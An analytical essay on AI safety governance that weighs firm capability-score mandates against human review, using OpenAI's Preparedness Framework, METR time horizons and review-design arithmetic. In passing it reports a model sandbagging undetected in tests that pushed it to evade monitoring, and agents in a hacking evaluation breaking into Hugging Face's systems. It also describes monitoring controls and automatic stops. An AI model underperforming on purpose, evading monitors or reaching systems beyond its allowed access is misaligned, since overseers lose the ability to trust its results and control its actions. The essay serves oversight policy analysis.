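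In 2000 William Grove and four colleagues combined 136 studies of this kind, all on human health and behaviour. On average, the formulas were about 10% more accurate than the experts. The formula was substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the method of analysis, and the experts in only 6% to 16%. The formulas' advantage did not depend on how experienced the experts were. The experts did relatively worse when their information included interviews, which is a concern for a company that relies on interviews with its staff.

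These results are too narrow to justify AI mandates. Researchers typically derived a formula from many past cases with known outcomes, then compared its predictions with an expert's predictions of the same outcome. The MELD score for liver patients is such a formula, but the ECI is not, because Epoch AI has no data on harm to fit it to. An expert who doubts that the ECI measures danger is therefore not making the mistake that Meehl documented.

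Meehl also described when to ignore a formula. If it gives a 90% chance that a man will go to the cinema on Friday, and he then breaks his leg, anyone who knows about the leg will predict better than the formula. An AI regulator would likewise want to be free to ignore a score when a strong model does badly only because it ran out of tokens.

People too often think they have found an exception that justifies overruling a score. Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li studied 15 firms that introduced a test for job applicants and let managers overrule it. Managers who overruled the test more often hired workers who left sooner. If these managers had mostly been acting on good private information, their workers should have stayed longer.

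### OpenAI's threshold for self-improvement

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains a rule that reads like a mandate. It deals with AI that speeds up AI research, and it has two levels. A model reaches "High" if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. It reaches "Critical" if it meets either of two conditions:

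- It is "a superhuman research-scientist agent". OpenAI calls this the leading indicator.
- It produces a generational improvement, like the one from OpenAI's o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and keeps this up for several months. This is the lagging indicator.

A High rating requires stronger security. At Critical, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that are good enough for that level.

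*OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the red line comes too late, that nobody can measure it, and that OpenAI certifies its own compliance.

The lagging indicator is accused of coming too late because OpenAI could make so much progress before it was met. If progress jumped to five times its 2024 pace and stayed there for six months, OpenAI would make 30 months of progress at the old pace, which the post calls roughly three years. A gradual rise to five times would add more. The post points out that Anthropic chose a factor of two, but the comparison is not quite fair, because crossing Anthropic's threshold doesn't require a halt, and a more drastic action justifies a higher threshold. The higher threshold is defensible only if OpenAI takes enough precautions before reaching it, and all the framework specifically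 requires at High is better security.

The complaint about self-certification still seems right. According to the post, outside organisations tested GPT-5.5 for biological and hacking abilities and for sandbagging, but none tested it for self-improvement. The self-improvement section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes five evaluations and names no outside tester, although the security company Irregular tested the same model's hacking abilities. Inside OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leadership accepts or rejects them, and a committee of the board oversees the result.

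The framework doesn't define a generation, equivalent progress or "several months". The post cites an Epoch AI estimate of how fast better algorithms have made pre-training (the initial training on text) more efficient, with a 95% interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. If two rates of progress were each that uncertain, and their errors were independent, a measured speedup of 5 would have an interval of about 2.2 to 11, so OpenAI could tell that research had sped up but not whether it had crossed the threshold.

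OpenAI does publish other measures. By mid-August 2026, its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour, according to Fortune (2026). This measures how much work the AI systems do, not how much they speed up research. GPT-6 Astra scored 78.05% on a test of 41 real bugs from OpenAI's experiments, below the company's indicative threshold for a High rating in AI self-improvement. In November, OpenAI rated the newer GPT-6.2 Astra as High (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier*, 2026).

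OpenAI therefore has usable tests for the lower level, but there is less evidence that it has them for the level that requires a halt. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate headings for evaluations of Critical ability in biology and in cybersecurity, but the corresponding heading for self-improvement covers only High. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) has a section on an "OpenAI Epoch Capabilities Index". OpenAI could use an index like this to define a generation, for example as the number of points gained between o1 and o3. The result would depend on the choice of benchmarks, as it does for Anthropic's index.

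The framework is also less automatic than the word "halt" suggests. Automated tests have "indicative thresholds", but the finding that a model has crossed a capability threshold also "reflects holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". People use the test results to decide whether the model is Critical, and the mandate applies only if they decide that it is. Even a firm mandate gives little protection if the people who would suffer from a halt control that decision.

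### What OpenAI did at a Critical threshold

OpenAI's rule for hacking also requires a halt at Critical, and the company had to apply it in August 2026. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached that level. It tightened its security and paused the work on Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements, while other work continued.

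In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September and judged its safeguards good enough for release. The model came out two days later. OpenAI had also stopped some frontier training for two weeks, but it did so because agents in one of its hacking evaluations had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

The 2025 framework did not define adequate safeguards for Critical models, so OpenAI decided what would be adequate while its own product was waiting. It was also rewriting the framework at the time, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI can reasonably reply that the rule requires a halt only until it has specified adequate safeguards, and that it did so. But an advance commitment loses much of its value if the company can set or change the terms once it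 applies.

### The proposed halt at a two-month time horizon

The LessWrong post proposes a more concrete rule, which is to halt when METR's time horizon reaches two months, as judged by an independent body. METR gives AI models tasks that it has also timed skilled people on. It then fits a curve to the model's successes and failures. If a task takes a person time $t$, the model's estimated chance of success is

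$$P(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\log_2 h-\log_2 t)}}.$$

The slope $\beta$ determines how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer, and $h$ is the 50% time horizon. When $t=h$, the exponent is zero and the chance of success is one half. A horizon of 12 hours therefore means that the model has an even chance of completing tasks that take a person 12 hours, though the model may finish them in minutes.

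The post uses two months because a good researcher needs roughly that long, without AI, to write a paper for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. It describes the figure as somewhat arbitrary and puts more weight on having a concrete commitment. Such a rule would avoid the question of how much of a company's speedup comes from AI. People who disagreed about whether a model had crossed the threshold would at least know which measurement could settle it.

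Even this rule leaves open whether its two months are calendar time or working time, which an enforceable version would have to state. The post gives an expected doubling time of 3.5 months and a hoped-for preparation time of roughly two years. Starting from 12 hours, the approximate record before Mythos Preview, the horizon would take about two years to reach two months only if those months run day and night, for a total of 1,460 hours. METR counts working time, and two months of work is about 334 hours, which the horizon would reach after 4.8 doublings, or 17 months. If Mythos Preview was already at 87 hours in April 2026, as one outside analysis estimated from its AECI score, the 334-hour threshold was less than seven months away.

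Measurement would be difficult too. Timing one person on each of 30 tasks of that length would take about 10,000 hours, or five years of full-time work. METR would probably have to extrapolate from shorter tasks, and the halt would then depend on the shape assumed for the curve beyond the data. Developers would also have reason to sandbag. The proposal is clearer than OpenAI's threshold, but an independent evaluator would still need a good deal of judgement to apply it.

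### Competition between developers

A mandate that binds only one company can put it behind its rivals. To account for this, OpenAI's framework lets the company lower its own requirements if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase overall risk, and announce it publicly. It must also remain more protective than the competitor. The LessWrong post calls this an escape hatch. The conditions are stricter than that term suggests, but OpenAI judges for itself whether it has met them.

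Rules that bind every developer would remove this excuse. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, proposes shared limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each one. The company suggests using perplexity, which indicates how well a model predicts text, as a common measure. Lower perplexity is better. A model with a perplexity of 8 is about as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely next words.

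Constantin notes that the proposal doesn't set the first limit, name anyone to check compliance or specify a penalty. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is a little harsh for an opening proposal, but a limit can't bind anyone until it has a value. A developer could also keep improving its models without crossing a perplexity limit, because reinforcement learning can make a model much better at carrying out tasks without making it better at predicting text.

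### The case for signals

The best reason to treat scores as signals for human judgement is that the available scores are not good enough to decide alone. Koessler and colleagues distinguish thresholds based on training compute, capabilities and risk. They would use compute only as a first filter and consider capabilities a better guide to risk. Risk thresholds are the most principled of the three and the hardest to apply because they limit the likelihood and severity of harm itself.

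Other industries use risk thresholds. American aviation rules allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance per flight-hour of a failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing. Engineers can estimate such chances from long experience with aircraft, but nobody has comparable data on AI catastrophes. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies base decisions mainly on capability thresholds and use risk thresholds to help set them. A risk threshold should inform those choices but not be the only basis for a strict rule. They would give risk thresholds a larger role if risk estimates improved, so they object more to the quality of the estimates than to firm rules.

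They also worry that a risk threshold may encourage companies to produce artificially low estimates. A company has much to gain from understating its estimate if that number alone decides the outcome, and less if it is one consideration among several.

*Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, treats thresholds as signs that a model warrants deeper inspection and, in some cases, stronger safeguards. It also warns that safety decisions may become more ad hoc if thresholds aren't set in advance. This approach is reasonable, though it suits the Forum's members, who keep the final decision. The brief leaves open how to determine whether a model has crossed a threshold, and much of the discretion lies in that judgement.

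Gasser and colleagues go further and object to combining benchmarks into one score at all. A model may become safer while its decisions become harder to understand, and a single number hides that trade-off. They prefer several measures that constrain one another. For instance, an employer that screens applicants with AI could track how well the system picks suitable people, whether it selects different groups at equal rates, and whether it still works on applicants from other settings. These measures are meant to discipline human judgement, not replace it. Gasser and colleagues also want regulators to focus more on who takes part in a decision and what counts as evidence than on the result a system has to achieve.

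Astra's hacking assessment shows what judgement can add. The model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI suspected contamination. It built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. It also had experts direct the model against a well-protected browser and operating system, where Astra found and exploited unknown flaws. Irregular's results were more mixed. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on one of its tests, compared with 34 for the previous model, but made no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI weighed this evidence and chose the stricter rating. A formula written a year earlier could hardly have accounted for a leaked benchmark, its replacement and two sets of expert findings that partly conflicted.

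Having several measures lets reviewers pick the one they like. Suppose each of three independent tests wrongly rates a dangerous model as safe 30% of the time. At least one will then do so 66% of the time, so someone who wants to release the model will usually have a result to quote. To prevent this, a regulator would have to announce how many alarming results are enough to require action, which brings back part of a mandate.

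### Gaming a review

Supporters of mandates reply that people can game discretion as well as scores. A developer facing a review can choose the reviewers, control what they see and keep arguing until they give in. Senior managers at the World Bank exploited a process in which experts were supposed to use their judgement to settle data. OpenAI's framework tells its Safety Advisory Group to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. This is sensible management, but it also encourages reviewers to look for ways to avoid a halt.

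It also matters who appoints and organises the reviewers. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a Financial Times report that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded its team for assessing catastrophic risks. OpenAI says the team still exists. Either way, a company can reorganise its own reviewers whenever it likes, whereas rewriting a published threshold at least attracts attention.

A manipulated review is also harder to detect than a manipulated test, because nobody can rerun the review meeting to check its result. This is partly why it has been hard to settle the dispute over Anthropic's decision that it had not crossed its own threshold.

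Reviewers can respond to a new trick, whereas a fixed formula will accept it until somebody changes the formula. The objection that discretion can be gamed is therefore strong against a developer's own staff but much weaker against independent reviewers who can demand new tests.

### How good does a review have to be?

Suppose a regulator assesses 100 models, of which 10 are dangerous. Its rule flags 80% of the dangerous models and 10% of the safe ones, so it flags 8 dangerous models and 9 safe ones. If the regulator must halt every flagged model, it halts all 17, 9 of them needlessly, and misses 2 dangerous ones.

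Now suppose that people review the 17 flagged models before any halt. They clear 8 of the 9 safe ones, but they also clear one that is dangerous. There is now only 1 needless halt, but there are 3 misses. If $F$ is the cost of a needless halt and $M$ the cost of a miss, the review saves $8F$ and adds $M$, so it is better only if

$$M<8F.$$

These reviewers are right about 15 of the 17 models, whereas the rule alone is right about 8. But a regulator that considers a miss 50 times as bad as a needless halt should still prefer the mandate. It should accept the review only if the reviewers would clear fewer than one dangerous model for every 50 safe models they clear.

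If each review also costs a tenth as much as a needless halt, the 17 reviews cost $1.7F$, and the condition tightens to $M<6.3F$. If commercial pressure leads the reviewers to clear 2 dangerous models instead of 1, the condition becomes $M<4F$ before counting the cost of the reviews. The regulator therefore has to ask which kind of mistake experts make, as well as whether they are more accurate than the score.

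### Rules about who decides

Several designs combine a firm trigger with some room for judgement. One is a rebuttable presumption, like the AI Act's for training compute, under which the developer must show that its model is an exception. If the evidence is inconclusive, as it often will be, the stricter rules apply. OpenAI did something similar in August when it tightened its controls because it could not rule out the Critical level. The regulator has to specify what would rebut the presumption, because otherwise developers with good lawyers will routinely overcome it.

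Another design stops the work automatically and lets a person restart it. This prevents harm during the review, and if the reviewers are slow or can't agree, the model stays halted. OpenAI uses small-scale versions of this design. When its monitoring system pauses an Astra task, ChatGPT users may have to review the action before the task continues. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that OpenAI's training jobs also stop automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. No committee could meet fast enough to do this. The company warns that its monitors will sometimes stop legitimate work, but a person can usually undo that mistake within minutes.

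An asymmetric override lets people depart from the score in only one direction. If the main worry is that a developer will persuade its reviewers to release dangerous models, the reviewers could be allowed to halt models the score did not flag, but not to release models it did. Suppose that in the last example they examine the 83 unflagged models, catch one of the 2 dangerous ones and needlessly halt 3 safe ones. The table expresses the total harm from mistakes as an equivalent number of needless halts, and leaves out the cost of the reviews.

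| Design | Needless halts | Misses | Cost if a miss is 5 times as bad | Cost if a miss is 50 times as bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halt every flagged model | 9 | 2 | 19 | 109 |
| Reviewers may release flagged models | 1 | 3 | 16 | 151 |
| Reviewers may only halt more models | 12 | 1 | 17 | 62 |

Letting reviewers release models works slightly better than the other two options when misses are only moderately bad, but it is the worst option when misses are very bad. In that case, the one-way override is the best by far. However, under the one-way override, a broken test can halt a harmless model that reviewers then cannot release. A regulator could allow a retest in such cases without letting reviewers ignore the result.

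Written reasons make overrides easier to check. The boards that grant exceptions to the MELD score already base their decisions on stated reasons. Reviewers of AI models could also record a probability, for example a 5% chance that specialists will find a serious fault within six months. After a few dozen decisions, a regulator could compare these forecasts with what happened and with what the score alone would have predicted. Most experts never get such a comparison, which is one reason they can remain overconfident throughout their careers.

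### Rules that repair the score

Other designs keep a firm trigger but make the score behind it less likely to mislead. A regulator can set limits on individual components so that a reassuring average doesn't obscure a dangerous skill. Under a template policy from METR, a model counts as below the "Pre-Hazard" thresholds only if it scores below the threshold on every listed benchmark. One benchmark is ProtocolQA, a test about laboratory procedures on which a human expert scored 79% and OpenAI's o1-preview 73.1%. (The Millennium Challenge Corporation similarly sets a minimum score for control of corruption, where higher is better.) Separate limits produce more false alarms. If each of ten tests wrongly flags a safe model 5% of the time, and the errors are independent, at least one will do so about 40% of the time.

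An uncertainty band covers scores too close to a threshold to settle a decision. British nuclear regulators treat a yearly risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 per plant as unacceptable and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. In between, the operator must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. An AI regulator could similarly halt models that score above 74, exempt those below 66 and review the rest. This would also reduce what developers gain by aiming for a score just below a threshold.

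Hidden tests guard against training on the questions, and OpenAI's replacement for ExploitBench served that purpose. They do less against sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms. OpenAI found that Astra could do this undetected in tests that pushed it to evade monitoring. The company's framework suggests basing decisions on a cautious upper estimate of what the model could do if it tried. A developer would then gain less from an unexplained low result.

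Outside evaluators address the problem of developers certifying their own systems, provided that the evaluators have enough access and don't depend on the developer's goodwill. Gasser and colleagues recommend using several evaluators with different incentives. A government institute may worry most about missing a danger, while a testing company may worry about losing its client. If both reach the same conclusion, there is more reason to trust it than if either had worked alone.

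Finally, a rule can expire. Gasser and colleagues want every major evaluation framework to carry a sunset clause, and benchmarks to become invalid unless someone periodically revalidates them. Warning signs would include sudden saturation, leading models with nearly identical scores, and benchmark gains that don't show up in real use. A threshold could lapse before its replacement is ready, leaving developers with none to meet. To prevent this, the old threshold could stay in force until the regulator adopts a new one, even if it is by then too strict. Gasser and colleagues also describe an American rule for AI in medical devices, under which companies specify in advance which changes they will make and how they will validate them. A regulator that published a similar plan for its benchmarks could update them without seeming to change the threshold for a particular company.

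### Pairing capability with safety

Under a capability score, developers get no credit for making a model safer. A proposal published by the Joint Research Centre addresses this by pairing a capability trigger with a safety trigger, so that a very capable model with weak safeguards would be treated differently from an equally capable one with strong safeguards.

The number of models halted depends heavily on how the capability threshold and the safety test are combined. Suppose that 20 of 100 models cross the threshold, 30 fail the test, and the two results are unrelated. A rule that requires both would halt 6 models, while a rule that requires only one would halt 44.

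Requiring both results before a halt rewards safety work, since a developer can avoid the halt by improving its safeguards. But it also means that a false pass on either test is enough to avoid a halt. This is a particular concern because more capable models tend to look safer on some safety benchmarks, so the most capable models could be the most likely to pass. Halting on either result alone would prevent this, but it would also halt many weak models that could do little harm.

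A compromise is to attach different actions to different results. A high capability score could automatically require an outside safety evaluation, and a model would face a halt only if it failed that evaluation. This would use the score to select models for closer examination, which it does fairly well, and base the more severe decision on evidence about danger.

### When a mandate is the better choice

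A mandate is easiest to defend when research has shown that the score predicts the outcome and people can check later whether the decisions were right. The liver score meets both conditions. General capability scores don't meet them for catastrophes, although a narrower score might for outcomes common enough to measure.

A mandate also makes more sense when there is little time to decide, even if the score is mediocre. An automatic stop that a person can reverse an hour later may be worthwhile even if most alarms are false, though the same score would not justify a permanent ban. When an action has minor consequences and can be reversed, $F$ is small, so a lower probability of danger justifies it.

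The remaining condition is that the decision maker has a strong interest in one answer, as any developer does when it judges whether to halt its own best model. For self-improvement, the conditions conflict. The scores are poorly validated, which favours a review, but the people who know the company's research best also have the most to lose from a halt, which favours an automatic trigger. Giving the decision to an independent body, as the LessWrong post proposes, removes much of this conflict without treating the scores as more valid than they are.
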